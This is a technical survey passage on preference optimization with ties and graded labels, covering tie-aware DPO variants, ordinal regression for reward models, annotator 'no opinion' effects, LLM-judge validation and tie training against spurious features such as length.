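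Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made the results worse on all three datasets. It also kept the policy closer to its starting point. A formula for the policy that DPO would reach under ideal conditions explains the second effect. If people prefer the first answer with probability γ, the ideal policy multiplies the starting policy's ratio between the two answers by

(γ / (1 − γ))^(1/β).

The factor is large for a clear pair, where γ is near 1. For a true tie, γ is one half and the factor is 1, so the ideal policy keeps the ratio it started with. That was therefore the training target for half the translation data.

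The training curves show how including ties also hurt learning on the clear pairs. On the Chinese–English data, the margins on clear pairs grew far less than they did without ties, while those on tied pairs hardly improved. The loss fell on the clear pairs and rose on the tied ones. DPO trained the model to prefer one of two nearly equal translations, and the gradients stayed large because the model never learned a consistent basis for that preference.

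The two tie-aware variants avoided this loss. Models trained with them translated and summarized about as well as models trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and they drifted less from the starting policy. At any given amount of drift, they scored higher. A developer could also reduce drift by raising β, without collecting ties, but the higher scores at equal drift suggest that the ties helped in a way that raising β alone did not.

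The trained models differed most clearly when Chen and colleagues used them to tell clear pairs from ties in held-out Chinese–English data. They gave each pair the most probable verdict under the Rao–Kupper formula. The figures are for β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs recognized | Ties recognized | Overall | Spread of margins on ties (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% | 13.2 |
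| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper variant, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% | 1.3 |

For most pairs of translations of almost identical quality, the model trained only on clear pairs gave an implied probability close to 0 or 1 that one was better. Its average margin on these ties was still close to zero, at 0.7, because large positive margins cancelled large negative ones. The Davidson variant, tested with its own formula, scored 73.8% overall, and its margins had a spread of 2.0. Some of its advantage in the overall score comes from the test, which applies the same threshold the variant was trained with. The narrower spread of its margins does not depend on that threshold.

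Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) presented the final version at the NeurIPS conference, adding gains over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. According to the slides for Chen's talk, the ties in mathematics came from a model that initially scored 70.9% on school-level word problems. It wrote eight solutions to each problem, and when all eight were correct, a random pair of them became a tie. The explanation in the slides is that the improvement comes from better preservation of correctness. This fits the mechanism, because ordinary DPO has to make one of two correct solutions less probable, while a tie-aware loss doesn't.

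In translation, the new ties were pairs that different quality metrics ranked differently, which is a questionable use of the label. The metrics may disagree because the translations are good in different ways or because one metric is wrong. In either case, one translation could still be much better than the other, but the tie loss pulls their scores together.

### The case for throwing ties away

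Many developers discard close pairs. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team trained with DPO only on pairs in which the chosen answer was rated better or significantly better, and the Qwen2 team used only the best and worst of several answers. The reasoning is that a policy improves by learning which answer to give, and a tied pair doesn't contain that information. Training on tied pairs also uses computation and, with ordinary DPO, makes the policy worse.

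*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* supports the practice. In this 2026 study, a language model with 125 million parameters labeled pairs for training a model ten times its size. The larger model scored 66.7% on the study's measure of quality when trained on all the labels, and 70.0% when trained on the 30% in which the small model was most confident. Training on human labels gave 65.7%. The doubtful pairs in the full dataset carried forced labels, so the experiment shows that guesses do harm, but not whether labeling those pairs as ties would have helped.

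Experiments by Guo and colleagues address that more directly, with mixed results. They built training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers, and counted equal scores as ties. With no ties in the training set, Mistral-7B scored 6.74 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench when trained with their variant, compared with 6.46 with ordinary DPO. That gain therefore came from the variant's threshold, which requires larger margins on clear pairs. Adding ties lowered Mistral's score, to 6.24 when they made up 30% of the data. With Llama 3-8B, the variant did best at 20% ties, scoring 6.91, compared with 6.74 without ties.

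Another test used ties that people had declared in a chatbot arena. When ties made up 17% of the training data, ordinary DPO's accuracy at predicting held-out preferences fell from 77.5% to 76.3%, while the tie-aware variant's rose from 76.8% to 78.5%. MT-Bench scores rose for both, from 5.50 to 5.71 for ordinary DPO and from 5.52 to 5.83 for the tie-aware variant. These differences are small and come from single training setups, but they are the most relevant evidence on whether people's own ties are worth keeping, and they mildly favour keeping them.

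A tie does contain information, because it shows that the margin between the two answers is small. Rao and Kupper made this point against models without ties in 1967. In the table of held-out translations, the model trained without ties extrapolates from clear pairs and ends up with confident preferences where it should have none. Ties between answers that differ in some irrelevant way can also make the model rely less on spurious features, as *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes.

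A developer who discards ties also has to identify them. If they use the current model's margins, they will lose pairs that the model hasn't yet learned to rank. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, studied training that alternates between labeling pairs and updating the model, with a limited labeling budget. They found that labels on pairs with small margins were generally more useful than labels on random pairs or pairs with large margins. So a small margin is a good reason to have a pair judged before deciding whether to discard it.

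### Weak judges that may decline to choose

In the Rao–Kupper model, the threshold α is a property of the judge. A weaker judge has a higher threshold and so sees ties where a better judge sees a winner. *When Labelers Stay Silent*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, builds on this idea. It reports that pairs too close for the labeler to tell apart are common even in standard preference benchmarks, and that forcing a choice on them adds noise that harms training. The proposed method lets labelers declare a tie, or "stay silent", and models these ties explicitly during training. It can also use tie signals in existing datasets, so it does not require new labels.

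The paper reports that labels from small language models allowed to declare ties produced better-aligned policies than labels from larger language models or human experts who had to choose. It concludes that allowing for a labeler's limits matters more than raising its ability.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a small judge can tell the answers apart in 60% of pairs, picks the better one in 90% of those, and guesses on the other 40%. If it has to choose a winner every time, 74% of its labels are correct (54% from judgement and 20% from luck), so a larger judge that is right 80% of the time is better. But if the small judge can output ties, only 10% of the winners it picks are wrong, compared with 20% for the larger judge, and the pairs it can't tell apart no longer push the policy in random directions.

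The comparison varies both the rule and the judge, so it gives no reason to prefer a small judge to a large one when both can declare ties. It also doesn't separate the benefit of modelling ties from the benefit of removing guesses. The 125-million-parameter judge also beat human labels in a comparison where the developers simply dropped the pairs it was unsure about. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that discarding such pairs achieves most of the gain in task performance, and that modelling ties also improves the calibration of margins and reduces drift.

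A judge that is allowed to tie may do so even when people agree that one answer is better. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of LLM judges, calls this "resolution loss". To detect it, the researchers had annotators label 200 pairs of equivalent answers and 200 pairs with graded differences in quality. A good judge should tie on the first group and find the better answer in the second. This check seems necessary before training on an LLM judge's ties. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3 and Qwen2 the same question about the same pairs, one declared four times as many ties as the other, so at least one must have had the wrong threshold for the purpose.

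### Both good and both bad

Two sound answers to the beginner's question may tie, and so may two answers that both recommend a language nobody supports any more. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas give both pairs the same probabilities because they use only the margin, which is zero in each case.

In DPO, where the reward is implicit in the policy's own probabilities, a tie loss is the same whether training doubles the probability of both answers or halves it, because the margin stays at zero. A developer would want the probabilities to rise for two good answers and fall for two bad ones. Similarly, adding 5 to both scores from a separate reward model doesn't change the loss, so the model can't learn from ties alone that both answers are bad.

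*When Labelers Stay Silent* therefore divides ties into "both good" and "both bad". The extra label lets training move the policy toward high-quality answers while holding back updates that would shift it arbitrarily. But "both good" requires labelers to judge each answer against a standard of quality, as well as comparing the two. For the mathematics ties in Chen's slides, the standard was correctness, and every tie was "both good" because all eight solutions had to be correct. For a question about programming languages, labelers would need to agree on what counts as good enough, and they may disagree about that even when they agree that the answers tie.

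Some annotation schemes already make part of the distinction. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators who checked trained models' answers could choose A, B, "Tie" for equally good answers, or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option works for an evaluation that only counts wins. As a training label, it would combine bad answers with ones the annotator couldn't assess, so a developer who used it to make both answers less probable would also penalize some good answers.

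## Degrees of preference, and what annotators do with more options

Even with a tie option, a label doesn't show whether the preferred answer is slightly better or far better. Many datasets therefore use a graded scale (survey researchers call it a Likert scale), with or without "about the same" in the middle. The grades give developers information about the size of the reward margin, which they could otherwise estimate only from many binary labels.

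### Discarding, hand-set numbers and learned thresholds

The simplest policy is to keep only the pairs with a clear winner, as Meta did for Llama 3. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that this wastes labelers' time, because it discards both the close pairs and the distinction between "better" and "significantly better".

For the earlier Llama 2, Meta had put the grades into the loss. A pair with margin d incurred a loss of

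−log σ(d − m),

where the offset m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A "significantly better" pair thus needs a margin of 3 to bring its loss down to 0.69, the value an ordinary pair has at a margin of 0. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplied the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1 instead, which has the same effect as showing the strong preferences to the model more often. Other developers use soft labels, which replace the winner with a probability, such as 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.75 for "slightly better".

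All these numbers are guesses. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, point out that none of the methods rests on a model of how people assign grades, and that developers have to tune the numbers again whenever the scale changes. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Thresholds divide the line of possible margins into intervals, one for each grade, and the probability of a grade is

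P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d).

The top grade has no upper threshold, and the bottom grade has no lower one. With only two thresholds, equally far from zero on either side, this is the Rao–Kupper model.

Suppose there are five grades, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. If the Python answer scores 1 higher than the JavaScript answer, a labeler calls the Python answer much better with probability 0.27, slightly better with probability 0.35 and about the same with probability 0.20. The two grades that favour JavaScript share the remaining 0.18. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to minimize the negative log probability of the recorded grade, so the data determine how large a score difference counts as "slightly better".

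The methods differ most when the margin is already large. The table shows how strongly a single label pushes the margin. A positive number means the label widens the margin, and a negative number means it narrows it. The last row uses the thresholds from the example.

| Loss | "Slightly better", margin 1 | "Slightly better", margin 3 | "Much better", margin 1 | "Much better", margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
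| Bradley–Terry | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Offset (1 and 3) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scaled (1 and 3) | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Soft label (0.75 and 0.95) | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.11 | −0.66 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A label of "slightly better" also implies "not much better". Ordinal regression and soft labels use this to reduce the margin between two responses' scores when it is too large for the label, whereas the offset and scaled losses keep widening it. For the top grade, ordinal regression is the same as Meta's offset loss, except that it learns the offset from the training data.

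When the thresholds are learned, training can inflate them and the scores without limit. Once a reward model places every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number greater than one lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty on the size of the thresholds. Their middle grade doesn't distinguish labelers who find the answers about equal from labelers who are unsure.

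### Do learned thresholds do better?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two human-graded datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested the reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a reward model gives the better answer the higher score, for a total of 12 comparisons between methods. They also tried three versions of their own approach: one with the same thresholds for both directions, one with separate thresholds, and an "all-threshold" version that penalizes a margin for every threshold it is on the wrong side of.

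| Method | Mean score over 12 comparisons | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, same thresholds both ways | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled loss | 69.4% | 2 |
| Offset loss | 69.1% | 1 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

The version with the same thresholds in both directions beat the one with separate thresholds in 10 of the 12 comparisons, though the paper calls it consistently superior. It beat all the other methods in only seven. When the base model was Mistral-7B, hand-set numbers did best in three of the four comparisons. Learned thresholds are not enough by themselves, since two of the three ordinal versions did worse on average than the offset and scaled losses. They seem to help when combined with the constraint that the order of the answers should not matter.

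On RewardBench, the ordinal model made 282 errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and the average margin on those errors fell much further, from 3.83 to 0.50. A policy can exploit large, confident errors, so this would be an advantage in training. But some of the fall may reflect a smaller scale, because the penalty on thresholds tends to keep all scores small. That part would not help with a method such as GRPO, which divides scores by their standard deviation and so removes any difference in scale.

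Learning scores and thresholds together recovered the exact grade on 29.7% of 448 held-out pairs and came within one grade on 72.5%. Training with a hand-set loss and fitting thresholds afterwards achieved at most 16.1% and 48.7%. Joint learning was also robust to annotators who use the scale differently. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one grade, the thresholds moved too, so average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

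### Labels that are right on average

Liu, Pan and colleagues avoid thresholds by turning each verdict into a number and using it as a soft label in the usual loss. The label is 1 for "A is better", 0 for "B is better", 0.5 for "same", and somewhere in between for slight preferences. These numbers are justified if, for every pair, the average label equals the share of the population that prefers A. Individual annotators may be far off as long as their errors cancel. The paper compares this to a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

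If 70% of people prefer the Python answer, binary labels meet the condition when 70% of them are "Python". With a "same" option, the condition also holds if 40% of labels are "Python" and 60% are "same", because 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Real labelers may not behave this way. The Rao–Kupper judges of the previous section, with ν = 3 and a margin of 1, would give an average label of 0.68, but the Bradley–Terry model requires 0.73. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators what the grades mean, for instance that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer this answer. That gives the label a definite value, but annotators then have to predict other people's preferences and not just report their own.

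The theoretical case for finer labels is that a binary choice adds random noise. An annotator who would have said "same" in effect has to toss a fair coin, and one who would have said 0.8 has to toss a biased one. In the example with 70% support for Python, the variance of a binary label is 0.21. If annotators use only the two options nearest to 0.7, the variance falls to 0.06 with three levels and 0.02 with five (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1).

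The coin toss leaves the expected loss unchanged, because the loss is linear in the label. With limited data, however, a flexible reward model can fit the tosses as if they were preferences. Learning theory measures this risk with the Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the best-fitting model in a class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training examples. This quantity appears in the bound on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that replacing binary labels with finer ones never increases the complexity, because the finer labels average over the tosses and leave no random outcomes for the model to fit. The theorem doesn't establish the size of the benefit, which has to be measured by experiment.

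For their first experiment, they took a dataset of 80,000 pairs and used a reward model with 27 billion parameters as the "oracle", treating its probabilities as the truth. They converted these probabilities into binary, three-level and five-level labels and trained two small models five times on each. On RewardBench, the Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 76.7% with binary labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the oracle's probabilities. The Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored 82.4%, 85.8%, 85.8% and 87.0% respectively. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, the differences were all below one percentage point.

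Most of the gain came from going from two options to three, and it appeared on unfamiliar data. The researchers generated all the labels to satisfy the averaging condition exactly and collected none from people, so the experiment shows what ideal annotators could contribute with a "same" button.

### How many ties are too many?

A second experiment kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties.

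| Share of ties | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Replacing a quarter of the wins with ties helped or did no harm in all four columns. Beyond 25%, the results were uneven. Gemma improved slightly on familiar data up to 50% but fell below its starting point on RewardBench, while Llama's best RewardBench score came at 75%. Differences of about a point are within the variation between runs. Accuracy collapses when all the labels are ties, because a reward model can satisfy them by giving every answer the same score.

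Ties improved the models' probabilities far more than their rankings. The researchers also measured how far those probabilities strayed from the oracle's, using a loss on which a model that always gives both options a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69. Without ties, Llama scored 1.04 and Gemma 6.48, both worse than that baseline. With 25% ties, they scored 0.33 and 0.60. In Chen and colleagues' translation experiments, too, ties mainly corrected overconfidence.

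Liu, Pan and colleagues use their results to argue against the Rao–Kupper model. They say that a football forecaster needs the probability of a draw, but a reward model only has to capture the general direction of preference. They also object that five levels would need several extra parameters to be tuned by hand. Ordinal regression weakens the second objection because it learns the thresholds from data. The first objection holds as long as the developer uses only the scores, but a judge that is supposed to report ties needs the probability of a tie.

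### Ratings or comparisons

A developer can also ask annotators to rate each answer separately, so two answers can get the same rating without anyone declaring a tie. To find out which format works better, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, collected both ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of answers. Annotators first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then compared the two on a six-point scale from "much better" to "much worse". They could say that neither answer was valid, but not that both were equally good. The researchers left out the tie to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look for small differences.

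In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators' combined comparisons still favoured one answer. Judged by those comparisons, a developer who treated equal ratings as ties would have been wrong about nearly half of these pairs.

Some pairs still ended up with a neutral label. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts and rounded the result. The average rounded to 0 for 22% of samples, because annotators had leaned in opposite directions. The researchers discarded these samples, along with the 10% of tasks on which verdicts were too widely spread. A zero of this kind reflects disagreement, but we cannot tell from it whether the two answers were equally good or two groups of annotators had opposite tastes.

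With Llama-3.1-70B as the base, a reward model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The best model trained only on comparisons used the scaled loss and scored 92.7, while ordinary Bradley–Terry training and Meta's offsets both gave 91.5. Training the ratings model further on comparisons with the scaled loss raised its score to 93.7, and extrapolating the change in the model's weights raised it to 94.1. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded, and that the two formats complement each other.

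The benefit of grades did not visibly carry over to policies trained with DPO. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, policies trained with the ordinary, offset and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with error margins of about 3 points.

Ratings and comparisons may also conflict even with more data. Ghafouri and colleagues cite psychological experiments from 1971 in which people chose A over B directly but rated B higher on a scale. If preferences depend on how the question is asked, neither format is just a noisier version of the other.

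### When several verdicts are correct

Even a careful annotator may think more than one option is right. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* and study how it affects the choice of an LLM judge. Developers usually ask people and candidate judges for one verdict per item and pick the judge that agrees with people most often.

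This can reward the wrong judge. Imagine 100 pairs of answers. People rate 40 of them as open, meaning that either verdict would be reasonable, but choose the longer answer when forced. One LLM judge also rates those 40 as open but chooses the shorter answer when forced. Another rates the longer answer as clearly better in all 40. If both judges agree with people on the other 60, the second gets 100% agreement and the first 60%, although only the first rates every pair as people do.

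Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every verdict they consider reasonable. They prove that forced choices show how common each response set is only if it is always clear which option a rater should pick, for example because raters can answer "maybe" and are told when to do so. For comparisons, they recommend a clearly defined "tie" option.

Guerdan and colleagues tested judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They measured how well a judge chosen for its agreement with people would later decide which outputs to block, or estimate how common a property was. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh of eight under forced-choice validation. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was best, and Claude's decisions to block or allow were 30% less consistent with people's. In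 the published version, which covers nine judges, they report losses of up to 31% from standard validation.

These worst cases rest on an assumption about people's response sets, which the researchers had to simulate because the datasets held only forced choices. They varied the probability that someone who chose the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one, over the range measured in the LLM judges. For the fluency of summaries, that range was about 0.1 to 0.53. When the simulated probability for people was below 0.2 or 0.3, selecting judges with the best forced-choice measure, which compares full distributions of verdicts rather than just majority verdicts, worked nearly as well as selecting them with response sets.

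The remedy needs fairly little data. With both kinds of rating for just 100 items, Guerdan and colleagues estimated how raters turn response sets into forced choices, and selected judges almost as good as those they found with complete information. They acknowledge that response sets may take raters more effort, which would raise the cost of each rating.

### The case for making people choose

Effort is also the best reason to withhold the extra options. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "no opinion" option. McClendon and Alwin (1993) note in *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability* that many believed the option improves data by removing answers with no opinion behind them. The opposing view is that it invites "satisficing", or settling for an answer that is good enough to get through the questionnaire. On this view, people who have an opinion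 choose "no opinion" to avoid the work of forming an answer.

*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) compared the two views using nine experiments in three household surveys. People with little education chose the "no opinion" option more often than others did. It was also more popular late in a survey, when people answered in secret, and among those who put little effort into answering. We would expect this pattern if people were avoiding work, although people with less education may also have fewer settled opinions.

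Krosnick and colleagues found that leaving out the "no opinion" option did not make the data worse. If the option removed mostly empty answers, leaving it out should have made answers less consistent over time. They concluded that "no opinion" options may keep researchers from measuring some meaningful opinions.

A paid labeler on the two-hundredth pair of the day has good reason to press "about the same" and move on, especially when the pair needs close reading. If annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference had had a tie button, they might not have recorded such fine distinctions, though the researchers did not test this.

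Ghafouri and colleagues start from the same survey tradition but worry about the opposite error, that a reward model learns from non-attitudes as if they were preferences. Removing their least consistent annotators flipped majority verdicts and also shifted average harmfulness ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random answers would mostly cancel out, so a shift that large means the inconsistent annotators leaned in one direction.

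The two positions can be reconciled. When a survey adds "I don't know", the shift in answers shows only that people use the option, and Krosnick and colleagues' results suggest that many of those people could have given a useful answer. Ghafouri and colleagues would detect empty answers by repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the options. These checks work with forced choices, so their proposal doesn't depend on a "no opinion" button.

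How far the survey results apply to annotation depends on the task. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is often more direct than giving an opinion on a public issue, and that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. Empty answers are a greater danger on questions about political neutrality, harm or emotional support. An annotator who chooses "equally good" has also answered the question, unlike one who chooses "no opinion", and may have read both texts closely first.

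Withholding a tie option doesn't stop annotators from skipping the work. A tired annotator can still pick the second answer without comparing the two, and that label will look like any other, whereas a surplus of ties from one annotator would be easy to spot. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the combined verdict favoured the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and most of that gap came from "slightly better" verdicts. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that annotators may have favoured whichever answer they read last.

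A two-step question can limit both risks. The annotator may first answer "about the same", but must then say which answer they would pick if they had to. Answering "about the same" therefore no longer saves any work, and the developer gets a forced label with a record that the preference was weak.

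## Training on ties to reduce reliance on irrelevant features

Besides correcting the scores of the tied answers, training on ties may change what a model relies on when it scores other answers. A spurious feature is a property, such as length or flattery, that correlates with preference in the training data without making an answer better. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue that training on ordinary comparisons makes models rely on such features, and that ties can fix this while more ordinary comparisons don't.

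### Why comparisons give weight to length

Their analysis represents each answer as a list of numbers, one per feature, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Length should get zero weight because, unlike accuracy, it doesn't make an answer better.

At the start of DPO training, when all margins are close to zero, each feature's weight moves in proportion to the average difference in that feature between winners and losers. If winners are longer on average, length gains weight from the first step, even if the labelers don't care about length. Winners may be longer because people who write careful answers also write long ones.

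Later steps could remove that weight again, so what matters is where training comes to rest. Let Q be the winner's lead over the loser in quality and L its lead in length, and let E stand for the average over all training pairs. While margins stay small, the weight on length settles at

(2/β) × (E[Q²] E[L] − E[QL] E[Q]) / (E[Q²] E[L²] − E[QL]²).

This is zero only if winners are longer by exactly the amount their higher quality predicts. Suppose β is 1, E[Q²] and E[L²] are both 1, E[QL] is 0.8, and winners lead by 0.20 in quality on average. Quality then predicts a lead of 0.16 in length. If winners are 0.16 longer on average, quality gets a weight of 0.40 and length gets a weight of zero. If they are 0.18 longer, the weight on quality falls to 0.31 and the weight on length rises to 0.11.

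Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't correct the weight, because the formula contains only averages over the whole population of pairs. A larger dataset just makes the estimate of the same wrong weight more precise. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues split a trained policy's shortfall into an estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow, and an error from changed conditions in deployment, which doesn't. The weight on length does harm only if conditions change, because length is a usable shortcut as long as longer answers are better.

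They hold that this happens even when every label is correct. That is generally true, but there is an exception. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and depend only on features the model can represent, a model trained on unlimited data will recover the true weights, including a zero for length. Length gets weight when it helps predict the winner beyond the quality the model can detect. This happens when labelers prefer long answers. It also happens with correct labels if the model detects quality imperfectly and length supplies some of the missing information. Real models do detect quality imperfectly, so developers can't count on the exception.

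### What happens when both answers win

For tie training, a developer needs pairs that are equal in quality but differ in spurious features, such as the Python answer and the same answer padded with pleasantries. The developer adds them to the dataset as ordinary comparisons, either choosing the winner at random or entering each pair twice, once with each answer as the winner. The training code stays the same. With both labels, a pair with margin m has a loss of

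−log σ(m) − log σ(−m),

which is lowest, at 1.39, when m = 0. It is 1.63 at a margin of 1 and 2.25 at a margin of 2.

Suppose the model scores the padded answer higher by a margin of 2. The label favoring the padded answer widens the margin with a force of 0.12, and the label favoring the other answer narrows it with a force of 0.88, so the margin shrinks. At a margin of zero the two forces cancel, and the pair no longer changes the model. The answers are equally good, so the weight on quality doesn't affect their margin, and training can only shrink it by reducing the weight on padding.

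In the numerical example, if ties make up 30% of the training data and the tied answers differ in length about as much as ordinary pairs do, the weight on length falls from 0.11 to 0.05. If the tied answers typically differ twice as much in length, that weight falls to 0.02, and the weight on quality recovers from 0.31 to 0.38.

Labeling a pair both ways has the same effect as counting a tie as half a win for each answer, which Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. The choice of pairs is new. Ties can reduce the weight of the spurious feature only if some of the tied answers differ in it. This may explain why Cheng and colleagues' video reward model learned to detect the artifacts of generated video even though its loss allowed for ties. Its close pairs came from a single generator, so both videos in a pair probably contained much the same artifacts.

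When annotators are forced to choose between equally good answers and pick either with equal probability, they already produce data for tie training. If undecided annotators tend to pick the longer answer, a tie button lets the developer replace their biased choices with random ones.

Chen and colleagues found that training on ties made ordinary DPO worse, which seems to contradict the above. But they used an automatic metric to choose the winner in each tied translation pair, so the labels were not random and could carry the metric's biases.

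### Hotels with misleading details

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues first checked the formulas on artificial data with five causal and five spurious features, and the learned weights matched the predictions. They then trained a small neural network on scrambled features, so that it could not read the causal and spurious parts separately. In the hardest test, they reversed the correlation between spurious features and quality.

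When trained without ties, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, and this barely changed as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When a quarter of the data were ties, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs. Ties made hardly any difference in small training sets, which fits the theory, because estimation error dominates when there is little data.

In the language model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also gave details such as building age, lobby size and number of employees, which correlated almost perfectly with quality in training (0.99) but did not affect it. The researchers trained one model without ties and two with 30% ties. In the "informative" ties, the hotels differed as much as possible in the irrelevant details,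 and in the "uninformative" ties they differed little.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties were added to the full set of ordinary comparisons, so the models trained on them also saw more data. The extra data alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because informative ties helped more than an equal number of the other kind. The model trained with informative ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. A leftover preference for the misleading details would produce the opposite pattern, so the test sets may differ in difficulty. It is therefore safer to compare models on the same test set than to compare one model's scores across test sets.

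For the hotel ties, the researchers accepted pairs whose quality differed by less than a set threshold, and none of the ties was exact. Accepting near-ties matters in practice because exact equality is rare.

### Which ties help most

A tied pair whose margin is already zero has no effect on training. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore studied which ties a developer should use when only some can be included. They trained a model on ordinary comparisons, used it to score a pool of ties, and kept those with the largest margins in either direction, which are the ties the model gets most wrong.

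The force of a tie grows with its margin, as tanh(m/2). A large margin also suggests that the two answers differ in the features the model relies on. Under simplifying assumptions about how tied answers differ, the expected reduction in spurious reliance is proportional to

m × tanh(m/2),

so ranking ties by the size of the margin is the best rule that uses only the margin. It doesn't guarantee that each tie helps. When a model has several spurious weights, correcting one can increase another, and a few ties in the experiments with artificial data did increase the overall reliance.

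The researchers repeated the hotel task and added one with real text. From a safety dataset, they took pairs of answers that each included one safe answer, and inserted emojis so that the safe answer usually had more. To make a tie, they removed every emoji from the safe answer and paired the result with the original. At test time, the safe answer usually had fewer emojis.

| Task, correlation reversed | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
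|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

In the hotel task, training on 300 selected ties worked better than training on 750 random ones. This advantage disappeared as the selection approached the whole pool. A more elaborate selection method, which estimates each tie's effect from the gradients and curvature of the loss, did about as well on the hotel task and worse on the emoji task.

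These ties were reliable because the researchers made them by changing only details they knew to be irrelevant. In ties collected from annotators, a large margin can also mean that the model is right and the annotators missed a real difference, and the selection rule would pick out those mistakes. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties and how many to use.

### Removing the peaks that a policy climbs

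*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses ties to limit reward hacking through spurious features in video generation. Annotators labeled individual videos "pass" or "fail" on criteria such as physical plausibility and deformed bodies. Every passing video counts as better than every failing one, and any two passing videos count as tied.

The Bradley–Terry loss on pass–fail pairs trains the reward model to score passing videos above failing ones, but it doesn't limit how much scores differ among passing videos. The model can therefore give a few passing videos extremely high scores because they share a shortcut feature. The policy then learns to produce more videos like them. The tie loss reduces these extreme scores by pulling the scores of passing videos together.

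Suppose a GRPO group has three good videos and one bad one, with scores of 6, 3, 3 and 0. The advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training reinforces only the highest-scoring video. If the scores are 3.2, 3, 3 and 0, the advantages are 0.68, 0.53, 0.53 and −1.73, and training reinforces all three good videos. But if all four videos are good and score 3.2, 3, 3 and 3, dividing by the small standard deviation gives the first an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Flattening the reward's peaks therefore gives little protection once almost all the policy's videos are good, unless the scores become exactly equal.

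Lian and colleagues trained the HunyuanVideo generator against reward models with and without ties. They measured the results with two automatic metrics, one for how realistic the people look and one for motion quality.

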